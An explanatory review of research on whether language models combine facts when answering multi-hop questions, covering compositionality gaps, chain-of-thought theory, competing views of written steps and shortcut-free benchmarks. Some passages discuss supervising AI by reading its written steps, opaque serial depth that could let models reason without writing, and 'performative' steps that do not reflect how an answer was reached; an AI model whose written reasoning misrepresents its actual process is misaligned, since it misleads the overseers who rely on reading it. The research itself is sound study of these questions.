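# Do Language Models That Write Out Their Steps Actually Reason? Evidence from Multi-Hop Questions

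## Multi-hop questions and what it means to reason through one

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires chaining two or more facts. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" involves the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, these questions to study whether and how the models reason. The questions are useful for this because they are short, have answers that anyone can check, and can be split into single facts that a researcher can test separately.

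*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the Imagine question to illustrate the observation behind much of this work. Models can answer it if they first write that the performer is John Lennon, but they frequently fail on questions of this kind when they must answer at once. Researchers disagree about what this difference shows. It matters in practice because some developers hope to supervise AI systems by reading what the systems write before they act, and whether they can do so depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything.

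Each fact in the chain is a hop. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) represents a fact as a triple of source, relation and target, so the example consists of (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). John Lennon, the target of the first triple and the source of the second, is the bridge entity, which the question never names. Longer chains have more bridge entities. One question in *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Answering it takes three hops, from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, then to Pixar, then to Emeryville.

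### Why writing the bridge entity down makes a difference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes how a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the numbers through a stack of layers, and converts the output into a probability for every token that might come next. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a position in the text take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the network again.

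Within this arrangement, results travel upward only. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, distinguish two channels between positions:

- **Attention:** layer ℓ at one position → layer ℓ+1 at the same or any later position.
- **Written token:** top layer at one position → chosen token → bottom layer at the next position.

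Suppose the network works out "John Lennon" at layer 20 while it processes the word "Imagine". Later positions can use that result only from layer 21 upward. If the network stores the fact about Lennon's spouse at layer 10, the forward pass gets the name too late to look up the spouse there, a problem Balesni and colleagues describe. If the model writes "John Lennon" instead, the name enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass, and every layer can use it, including layer 10. The name also stays in the text as input to every later pass, whereas an unwritten bridge entity exists only as activations partway up the stack.

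Tirosh and colleagues calculate that a written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and nothing else the network computed at that position reaches the bottom layers. This matters little for a two-hop question, since the second hop requires only a name.

Silent composition, in which the network combines facts internally without writing the bridge entity, may still be possible. If the network stores the first fact in an earlier layer than the second, one pass can use both in order. Balesni and colleagues point out that facts scattered evenly over the layers would be in the right order half the time, and more often if the network stores some of them twice. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts an upper limit of 11,662 on the number of elementary operations that the largest of Google's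 Gemma 3 models can carry out in sequence between one written token and the next. This limit does not prove that two lookups fit into a single pass, but it gives no reason to think that they do not. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far models compose silently.

### The conditions that experiments compare

Most experiments keep the question the same and vary what comes between it and the answer. In one condition, the model writes freely before it answers. This text is the chain of thought, or the written steps, and a bridge entity that appears in it is a sub-answer. Balesni and colleagues got these steps by telling the model to answer "step by step".

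In direct answering, the model must give the final answer with nothing before it. Balesni and colleagues asked for this in the prompt, but an instruction is not always enough, because developers have trained many recent models to reason in writing before every reply. The reliability of a direct-answering score therefore depends on how well the experimenter prevents such reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which offers no way to switch the reasoning off. He wrote the start of the model's reply himself, showed it twenty worked examples and capped the output at 20 tokens. He also marked a response wrong if it came with reasoning or put an explanatory phrase before the answer, even when the answer was right. He still put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a little under 10%.

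A third condition replaces the steps with filler text. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These tokens give the network more positions at which to compute, but they do not bring Lennon's name back to the bottom layer. If filler helped as much as written steps, the benefit of steps would have to come from the extra computation rather than the content of the steps.

Experimenters can also alter the steps and let the model finish. If they change "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" to "The performer of Imagine is David Bowie", a model that relies on the line should answer "Iman", and one that ignores it should still answer "Yoko Ono". Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, also changes intermediate answers, but for another purpose. It stores a list of changed facts outside the model. The model writes a tentative answer to each sub-question and, before continuing,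 replaces the answer if it conflicts with the list. Because the prompt tells the model to adopt the correction, MeLLo's success cannot show how much a model relies on its steps without such an instruction.

### Measuring failure to combine

A model that answers the Imagine question wrongly may simply not know who performed the song. To separate ignorance from failure to combine, researchers first ask each hop on its own ("Who performed Imagine?", "Who is John Lennon's spouse?") and keep the questions whose hops the model all gets right. In this literature a model "knows" a fact when it passes that check. Let R be the number of those questions that the model then answers correctly as a whole, and W the number that it answers incorrectly:

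compositionality gap = W / (R + W)

composability = R / (R + W)

Every question falls into R or W, so the two shares add up to one as long as both come from the same model, questions and condition. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, restate it and report that the early finding about OpenAI's GPT-3 models still holds for newer models.

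Zhong and colleagues built the MQuAKE benchmark by drawing chains of two to four facts from the public database Wikidata and having ChatGPT turn them into questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted two open models' answers to MQuAKE questions in *Layer-Order Inversion*, a study of where in the network bridge entities become readable. Of the two-hop questions for which Meta's Llama 3 8B answered each hop correctly on its own, it got 609 right and 420 wrong. Its gap is 420 / 1,029, or about 41%, and its composability is 609 / 1,029, or about 59%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

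| Model | Hops | Right (R) | Wrong (W) | Composability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 59% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 477 | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 41% | 59% |
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 233 | 298 | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 133 | 366 | 27% | 73% |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 42 | 178 | 19% | 81% |

Llama's four-hop result is odd. If each additional link succeeded independently at the two-hop rate of 59%, composability would drop to about 35% with three hops and 21% with four, but it is 41% for both. The longer chains may end in answers that are easier to guess, or the model may reach some answers by a shortcut that skips a hop. We can't tell which from the counts. Liu and colleagues also have no category for questions that a model answers correctly despite failing one of the hops, although that count would be informative.

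How the questions were asked matters as much as the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues report that the models always chose the most probable next token, but they do not give the prompt or say whether the models could write out steps before answering. Their interest in what happens inside the network suggests that the models answered directly. Without the prompt, though, the 41% is best read as an illustration of the formula rather than a measurement of silent composition.

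<br>

The original benchmark paper is more explicit about its method. Zhong and colleagues showed the model sample questions with answers, put each multi-hop question in three wordings, and counted it as correct if the model got any of the three right. They had also kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, so its accuracy on the benchmark is also its composability. That accuracy was 40.5%, compared with roughly 33% from adding up the GPT-J rows above. Written steps did not help this small model from 2021, which scored 39.5% with them. Surprisingly, Liu and colleagues list 1,627 questions on which GPT-J missed at least one single fact, although Zhong and colleagues had filtered the benchmark to contain none. A difference in prompts probably explains this. If so, even R + W, the number of questions whose facts the model "knows", depends on the prompt.

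The set of questions also differs between models. The Llama rows cover 2,508 questions and the GPT-J rows cover 1,250, so any difference between the two models' gaps may partly reflect the different questions.

Some papers use "compositionality gap" for a different quantity. *AgentCoMa* (2025) introduces a benchmark whose problems combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. Models got both steps right in isolation on 80% of problems and the combined problem right on 51%, and the paper reports the difference of 29 percentage points as the compositionality gap. The share defined above would be at least 36% on those figures, because models solved at most 51 of every 80 problems for which they got both steps right in isolation.

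A gap should also be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. On four kinds of two-step task, Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that writes out its reasoning before answering. We can't credit the whole difference to the written reasoning, because OpenAI has not disclosed how else the two models differ. The models also had to infer the task from ten pairs of input and output. Given song titles and years, for example, they had to work out that each year was the artist's year of birth, a step that a question in plain words does not require.

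### Three meanings of "actually reason"

Even a model with a small gap could reach the right answer to the Imagine question in very different ways. People who ask whether a model actually reasons may mean any of three things.

**The answer comes from combining the component facts.** The model gets from "Imagine" to Lennon and from Lennon to Ono, whether or not it writes out the steps. It fails this standard if it has read "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together so often that it links them directly. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both kinds of processing in one model, Llama 3 3B. When it had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, they could detect the English opposite inside the network before the Spanish answer. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it produced correct years even when they could detect no trace of the director. A missing trace is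 weaker evidence than a visible one, because the method may fail to detect a name that the network represents.

**The written steps cause the answer.** Researchers can test this by removing or changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. A model might combine the two facts without writing them out, settle on Yoko Ono, and then write a sentence about John Lennon that doesn't affect the answer. It would meet the combining criterion but not this one. In another model, the written words "John Lennon" might lead to the answer "Yoko Ono" whatever the question asks, even if it asks for the performer's father. That model's written step does cause its answer, but the model hasn't used the fact that Ono was Lennon's spouse.

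**The ability extends to new combinations.** The Imagine question is a poor test of this because the training data may have included both the question and its answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and trained four existing models on them. They then asked questions that were not in the training data, such as where Russ's spouse was born. The models did well when they wrote out their steps but no better than chance when they didn't, so whether a model meets this standard can depend on whether it writes out its steps.

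A model can also learn to combine some of its facts but not others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer from scratch on invented symbols. It learned all the single facts, along with two-hop questions built from some of them. It could then answer new two-hop questions without written steps, but only when the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. When the second fact had appeared in training only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model had learned both facts. In the Lennon example, such a model could name the spouse of the performer of Imagine if it had been trained on the spouse of the author of *In His Own Write*, a book by Lennon. It would fail if it had learned about Lennon's marriage only as a separate fact.

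## Four views of what the written steps are

Researchers generally agree that written steps make language models more accurate on multi-hop questions, but they disagree about why. Some hold that models reason by writing the steps, and others that the steps are for show. A third group thinks that models combine facts without writing and use writing to go further, and a fourth that models recall familiar patterns whether they write or not. A position between the first two treats the text as stored working state that the model needs, though it may explain nothing. The four views overlap because some concern where the answer comes from and others whether the text helps to produce it.

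### The writing does the reasoning

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input lets it do more operations in parallel but barely more in sequence. Some problems seem to need more sequential operations as they get longer. One example is tracking where five cups end up after a series of rearrangements. There is no known way to do this in a number of parallel rounds that stays fixed as the number of rearrangements grows. If the model writes down the arrangement after each rearrangement, each forward pass has to apply only one.

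Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that combine on-off signals. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, which checks whether most of the incoming signals are on.

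Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers at once. They then work out what written steps add, for an input of length n:

| Number of written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, the class that needs working memory proportional to log n |
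| Proportional to n | Every problem that involves tracking a fixed set of states, such as the cups, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The two middle rows follow from a pair of bounds. Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that transformers can solve with t written steps. Then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

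The left side means that a transformer can do with t written steps whatever a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can do in t moves. To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal build a transformer in which each written token records one move. The transformer uses attention to find, in the earlier tokens, what the machine last stored at its current place in memory. The right side means that a machine with about t + log n cells of memory can do whatever a transformer can do with t written steps.

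*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* uses circuits to reach a similar result. With T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, since each token can hold the output of one gate. Without written steps, a transformer that uses fixed-precision numbers is limited to problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰ because its circuits have no majority gates.

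These theorems concern which computations a network could perform with some setting of its weights. They do not show that training will find such a setting. The proofs also idealise the network. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses attention that divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and ignores the rest. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists other choices that affect such results, including numerical precision and how the network encodes position.

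### Whether the assumptions still hold

The claim that a transformer cannot track the cups in one pass depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that circuits solve at a depth proportional to log n. Theorists believe this but have not proved it. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if the two classes were equal, a constant-depth circuit could do it, and the argument would lose its main example. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that TC⁰ and L are both smaller than P and NL. NL contains the problems that a machine with logarithmic memory could solve if it could always guess the right move.

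These assumptions are worth checking because AI systems settled several questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. The biggest upset was the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on that hypothesis, but Merrill and Sabharwal's do not.

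A result in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) comes closer because it involves the class L. The result is that L = RL = BPL, so random choices add no power to a machine with logarithmic memory. L and NL may still differ, however, because perfect guessing is stronger than random choice. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

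The assumptions therefore appear to be neither proved nor disproved as of December 2026. Part of the argument does not depend on them. Mathematicians proved decades ago that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). A transformer with fixed-precision numbers therefore cannot compute it in one pass for strings of every length, but it can if it writes a running result after each digit.

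### What happens when the steps disappear

Knowing that some transformer needs written steps does not tell us how far a particular trained model relies on them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, address this by defining the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. Suppose that a model writes its steps and someone then replaces them with text that does not depend on them, such as filler tokens. He and colleagues prove that accuracy after the replacement cannot exceed the ceiling:

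accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the steps − ceiling

If a model scores 90% with its steps on a task where it can score at most 30% without them, replacing the steps must lower its score by at least 60 percentage points. This holds however developers trained the model, because the 30% ceiling reflects a limit on what the network can compute when it answers.

He and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained from scratch. One task was a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, so a guess is right about 1.7% of the time. Models that wrote out each intermediate arrangement solved sequences of every tested length, from 8 to 128 moves, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Models that learned to write fewer steps than moves did not solve the task. Larger open models, given the same problem in words, also fell to chance without their steps.

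### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but real models have a fixed size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of elementary operations between one point that a person can interpret and the next. In an ordinary transformer the interpretable points are the tokens, so the measure covers the computation possible within a single forward pass. Because different circuits can compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size.

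Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. For the largest Gemma 3 model and a text of T tokens, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17, which gives the earlier figure of 11,662. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the bound. Filler therefore lets the model do more operations in parallel but hardly increases how many it can do one after another. A written step that feeds into the next one starts another pass, which allows thousands more operations in sequence.

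This part of the case applies only to standard transformers. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their internal activations back into the bottom layer in place of a written word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if people could not interpret these activations, the model's opaque serial depth would grow with every round of feedback. The model could then carry out long reasoning without writing any of it down.

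### Why depth does not explain failure at two hops

A two-hop question takes two lookups, however long the question is. If a circuit of depth d can do one lookup, a circuit of depth 2d can do two, and 2d is still a constant. The theorems therefore don't rule out a transformer that answers every two-hop question in a single pass.

The theorems also don't explain why writing one name helps. A written bridge entity adds only a few forward passes, and He and colleagues prove that any fixed number of passes still amounts to a constant-depth circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which even a logarithmic number of steps would help. Yet writing "John Lennon" can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The reason must be what a particular network has learned and how it stores it. One possibility, described above, is that the network stores the second fact in too early a layer.

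Another view, from Prystawski and colleagues in *Why think step by step* (2023), is that intermediate steps help because related things appear close together, both in models' training data and in people's experience. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. A text about France often mentions Paris, and a text about Paris may mention its oceanic climate, but few texts connect "the capital of France" directly to "oceanic climate". A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can rely on two associations it has seen often.

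In terms of probabilities, let a be the starting point, b the possible intermediate answers and c the final answer. If a has no bearing on c once b is known, then

P(c | a) = Σ P(b | a) × P(c | b), summed over all b

A model that has rarely seen a and c together will estimate the left side poorly if it has to learn that side directly. It can still estimate both factors on the right side accurately, and writing b lets it use them one at a time.

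This argument applies to short chains as well as long ones because it does not depend on depth. It also implies that written steps should help most when the two ends of the chain seldom occur together. Depth alone gives no reason to expect this, since two questions with the same number of hops need the same number of lookups. However, the argument does not rule out silent composition. A network could in principle carry out the sum internally, and the data explain only why it may not have learned to.

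### The writing is a display

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argued in 2025 against treating the text that models write before answering as a record of thoughts. Models learn to write such text from human examples, and developers then often reward them for correct final answers. Neither kind of training requires the text to describe the computation that leads to the answer. A model may write "wait, let me check that" because people write it in worked solutions, whether or not the model then checks anything.

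In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call written steps performative when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They compare this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers tell their listeners what is relevant. People who read a model's steps tend to assume that the model is a cooperative speaker, but training may not have made it one.

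Boppana and colleagues do not apply this to all written reasoning. They found early confidence mainly on easy recall questions, and much less on difficult science questions. It is unclear where an ordinary two-hop question falls on that scale, since it requires both recalling two facts and combining them.

The strongest evidence against the view that the written steps are purely decorative comes from removing them. He and colleagues found that open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems when they had to answer without their steps. However, these problems are far harder than naming a singer's spouse, so the steps could be essential for the mathematics problems but unnecessary for easy multi-hop questions.

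A more modest version of the view is only that the ordinary meaning of the steps is an unreliable guide to what they do. The text may help the model reach the answer, though not in the way a reader would suppose, so a drop in accuracy cannot refute this version.

### An intermediate position: stored working state

*State over Tokens*, a 2025 paper by Mosh Levy and colleagues, takes an intermediate position. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as arguing that written steps are best understood as "externalized computational state". On this view, the model stores partial results in the text and uses them in later passes. The text can be essential to the answer without explaining how the model reached it.

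Similarly, when someone adds a column of figures on paper, the small 1 written above it lets them carry on but doesn't show which digits produced it. The written name "John Lennon" gives the model what it needs for the second hop, but doesn't show whether the model found the name by looking up who performed "Imagine" or by picking the musician most often mentioned with the song.

Du and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell from the text which steps matter. They stopped a model at each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The importance of a step is the change in that share when the step is added:

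importance = share of matching answers with the step − share without it

While solving a geometry problem, one model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup. This sentence had no effect on the share. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the share rose from about 52% to about 94%. Both sentences look like similar self-checks. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps by reading them, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what the measurements showed.

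He and colleagues report another result that fits this position. Shuffling the sentences of the written steps did no harm, while shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as deleting all the steps. Sentence order matters in an explanation but need not matter in a collection of stored results. However, finished steps often contain the final answer, in which case the model may only have had to find and copy it.

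The written steps for multi-hop questions are relatively easy for people to interpret, because the partial result is usually a name that means the same thing to the reader and the model. But a model could store that result in another form, such as initials or a description. The theorems about written steps would still hold, since He and colleagues do not assume that anyone can read the text.

### Models combine facts silently, and writing extends what they can do

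People who emphasise silent composition can accept all the theorems. They point out that a forward pass has room for thousands of successive operations, and that two lookups may take up only a small part of it. In their view, a model that fails at two hops has not learned to use this room well. Newer models might do better without any change in the basic design, and Greenblatt has reported that some recent ones answer two-hop and three-hop questions directly.

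The small transformers that He and colleagues trained also give some support. Without written steps, the models could still follow the rearrangements up to a certain length, which increased with the number of layers, so they were carrying out several dependent steps in one pass. But the comparison with multi-hop questions is imperfect, because these models were trained only on that task and the input listed every move. A language model that answers the Imagine question has to retrieve both facts from its weights, and it cannot begin the second retrieval until the first has produced a name.

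Du and colleagues' comparison of model sizes supports the same conclusion. Across three Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, the share of responses that were likely from the first step to reach the right answer rose from 25% to 39%. Most of the larger models' advantage came from these responses. The problems were mathematical and some may have appeared in the training data, so better recall could explain part of the increase.

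This view and the view that writing does the reasoning largely agree about long chains, since both accept that a single pass has too few layers for a long enough chain. On short chains, they disagree about how many hops a model can manage without writing them out, whether that number rises as models improve, and whether it holds for any pair of facts or only for some. For people who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their steps, the number matters more than the principle that a limit exists.

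### Both kinds of success are recall

The remaining view is the most sceptical about reasoning, because it applies to written answers as well as silent ones. Nouha Dziri and colleagues made the best-known case for it in 2023. They drew multi-step problems as graphs, with a node for each intermediate result and arrows for the operations between them. They argued that transformers often solve these problems by matching parts of the graphs to similar parts seen in training. Such a model has no general procedure for the task, so it should do well on familiar combinations and badly on unfamiliar ones of the same difficulty.

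Small errors also add up under this account. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get a whole chain of k steps right with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 81% for two steps and 35% for ten. Writing the steps down does not remove the problem, because every written step is another chance to match the wrong pattern.

Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell as the graphs became deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal cite the same finding as support for the limits on transformers that answer immediately. Depth alone therefore cannot decide between the two explanations. A better test keeps the number of hops constant and varies the familiarity of the facts or their combination.

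The size of the familiar pattern also matters. A model that recalls two facts separately and combines them for the first time still meets the combining criterion. Since everyone accepts that models recall single facts, the view is distinctive only if it means that the combination must be familiar too.

The strong form of this view is hard to reconcile with what models can now do when they have space to write out their steps. The OpenAI model that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis cannot have recalled a proof that nobody had written. It may well have assembled the proof from familiar techniques, as mathematicians do, but the sceptics said models lacked the ability to combine known pieces in a new way. This does not settle how an ordinary model answers an ordinary two-hop question, since a system capable of new combinations may still take a shortcut when one is available.

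### What each view leads us to expect

The table shows the expected outcomes under the plain form of each of the four views for a two-hop question whose component facts the model knows. The last row covers the intermediate position. In the column for altered sub-answers, the experimenter has changed John Lennon to David Bowie.

The theorems imply nothing about filler at two hops, because a constant-depth circuit can do two lookups. The entry for the writing view is based on the more specific idea that the name has to return to the bottom layer. No single column is enough to show which view is right. For example, lower accuracy in direct answering is compatible with every view except that the writing is a display.

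| View | Sub-answer hidden | Sub-answer replaced by filler | Sub-answer altered | Newly learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writing does the reasoning | Accuracy drops sharply | Accuracy stays low | The answer changes to match ("Iman") | Success with written steps, failure without |
| The writing is a display | Little change | Little change | The answer stays the same ("Yoko Ono") | Similar accuracy with and without written steps |
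| Models combine facts silently, and writing extends this | Accuracy well above chance, but lower with more hops | Some improvement possible from extra parallel computation | The answer changes on some questions and not on others | Some success without written steps |
| Both kinds of success are recall | Accuracy depends on how familiar the whole question is | Little change from direct answering | The answer tends to return to the familiar one | Failure without written steps, and success with them only on familiar types of question |
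| Intermediate position: the writing is stored working state | Accuracy drops if the model needs the stored name | Accuracy stays low | The answer changes to match, even if other sentences contradict it | Success if the text holds the bridge entity in a form the model can use |

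## Whether right answers come from combining facts or from shortcuts

A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without combining the facts it depends on. When asked where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters, a model may identify the manufacturer as the Coca-Cola Company and then recall that the company is based in Atlanta. Or "Fanta" and "Atlanta" may have appeared together so often in its training text that it links them directly, without identifying the manufacturer. Both methods give the same answer, so a high score is evidence of combining facts only if the questions exclude such shortcuts.

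### Reading tests that needed only one hop

Researchers first found this problem in reading tests, which supply the facts as text along with the question. HotpotQA (2018) gives the system ten Wikipedia paragraphs per question. Two contain the facts it is supposed to combine, and the other eight are distractors. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that read each paragraph separately, so it could not use a name from one paragraph when reading the next. It still scored 67 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The best competing system scored about 70.

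One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. The model is meant to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it gives the former name, so a model could answer without linking the reserve to the bonobo.

People can skip hops too. On 200 HotpotQA questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82 with one of the two essential paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues checked 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 required two hops. In 35 the distractors were too weak, 26 contained more clues than needed, 8 involved only one fact, and 4 had faulty answers. Harder distractors cut the system's score to 47, but retraining on similar ones raised it to 60.

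In *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (Zhang, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 73 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly but picked out both essential facts for only 66. It therefore got at least seven right without picking out both facts. Some of those answers may have come from memory, since the model answered 40 of the questions without being given any paragraphs.

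Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, explained why shortcuts are especially attractive on long chains. Suppose a system gets each hop right with probability p, and can guess the last answer without the earlier ones with probability r. For a chain of k hops, its chances are:

making every hop: pᵏ

skipping to the last hop: r

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each hop right (p = 0.8) and a 50% chance of getting the right answer from a shortcut that skips the hops (r = 0.5). Working through the hops then gives the right answer 64% of the time on two-hop questions but only 41% of the time on four-hop questions, where the shortcut is the better strategy.

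Trivedi and colleagues built their dataset, also called MuSiQue, by joining pairs of single-hop questions. They kept a pair only if trained models did poorly on the second question with the bridge entity blanked out. "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is a suitable second question because "Who succeeded ___?" could have many answers. Only about a quarter of the candidate second questions passed. They also kept facts in the test questions out of the training questions. A system that could read only one paragraph scored 65 on HotpotQA and 32 on MuSiQue. It would have scored 59 on MuSiQue without the blanking check, and 85 if the training and test questions had been split at random.

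Another system, which answered each MuSiQue question in one step, scored about 42 whether the question had two, three or four hops. A system that answered the sub-questions one by one fell from 58 on two-hop questions to 28 on four-hop questions. We would expect a flat score from a system that skips hops, but a flat score doesn't prove that the system skips them. Skipping hops may also explain why Llama 3 8B's composability is the same on three-hop and four-hop MQuAKE questions.

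Dataset builders still worry about shortcuts. Annotators for *Omanic* (2026), a newer multi-hop dataset, check whether its four-hop questions require every step.

### Shortcuts in a model's memory

When a language model answers from memory, it has no paragraphs to choose from, and its shortcuts come from its training data. The two most important kinds are named after the parts of a fact (subject, relation and object).

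**A subject-object shortcut** links the head entity (the one named in the question) directly to the answer, as with Fanta and Atlanta. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) describes the single-hop version, in which a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" because that is the place most often mentioned with him, regardless of the word "born".

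A model takes a **relation-object shortcut** when it links the wording of a question to a popular answer, whoever the question is about. Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B correctly named Albert Einstein as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the actress Turid Balke was born. But it also answered "Albert Einstein" when the prompt mentioned neither Balke nor any particular year.

Elazar and colleagues estimated that both kinds of association influenced how 32 older models answered single-hop questions. They inferred this statistically from existing data because retraining every model on altered text would have been impractical.

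Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for shortcuts between the first and last entities in 3,000 MQuAKE chains. In more than two-thirds of the chains, the two entities appeared together somewhere in Wikipedia. Fanta and Atlanta appeared together 25,834 times. Jerry Rivers never appeared with Donald Trump, the answer to a question about the head of state of Rivers's country.

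When the first and last entities in a question often appear together in training text, a model can learn a shortcut between them, but this does not show that it uses one. Editing a fact inside the model is a more direct test. Suppose a model has learned that the next Olympic Games will be in Japan, and researchers change the host country to France. Asked for the host continent, a model that works it out from the country should now answer "Europe", while one that has linked the Games directly to Asia will still answer "Asia". Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of failures after such edits to shortcuts, and the first and last entities in those cases tended to appear together more often.

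### How SOCRATES excludes shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove both kinds of shortcut from a test of silent composition. Their dataset, SOCRATES, contains two-hop prompts written as unfinished sentences. In their running example, the model must complete a sentence by naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States.

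They began by choosing relations from Wikidata that are rarely combined in ordinary text. For instance, many people share a birth year, and few texts mention a person together with that year's Nobel laureate. They left out facts that change, such as who runs a company, and cases where a different fact gives the same answer. The Johansson example is such a case, because the United States is also her country of birth.

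A name can also reveal the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does. Yang and colleagues asked two small commercial models to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the case if either was right. About 100,000 cases remained at this stage, including the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

Yang and colleagues next checked for subject-object shortcuts. Most developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers used a proxy corpus of about 4.8 billion unique documents from six public collections. They removed every case in which any document contained both the head entity and the answer, under any of their listed names, which left about 32,000 cases. Questions about years outnumbered the rest, so they reduced the number of those, leaving 7,232 cases covering 17 combinations of relations.

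Relation-object shortcuts depend on the model, so Yang and colleagues checked for them during testing. They adapted a method from Biran and colleagues, who had given models the question with the head entity missing and again with the first relation missing. Yang and colleagues used one prompt that mentioned only "the person" and another that left out the first hop. They discarded a case as guessable if the model correctly answered both the full question and either shortened version. They also discarded answers in which the model wrote the bridge entity first or listed several candidates.

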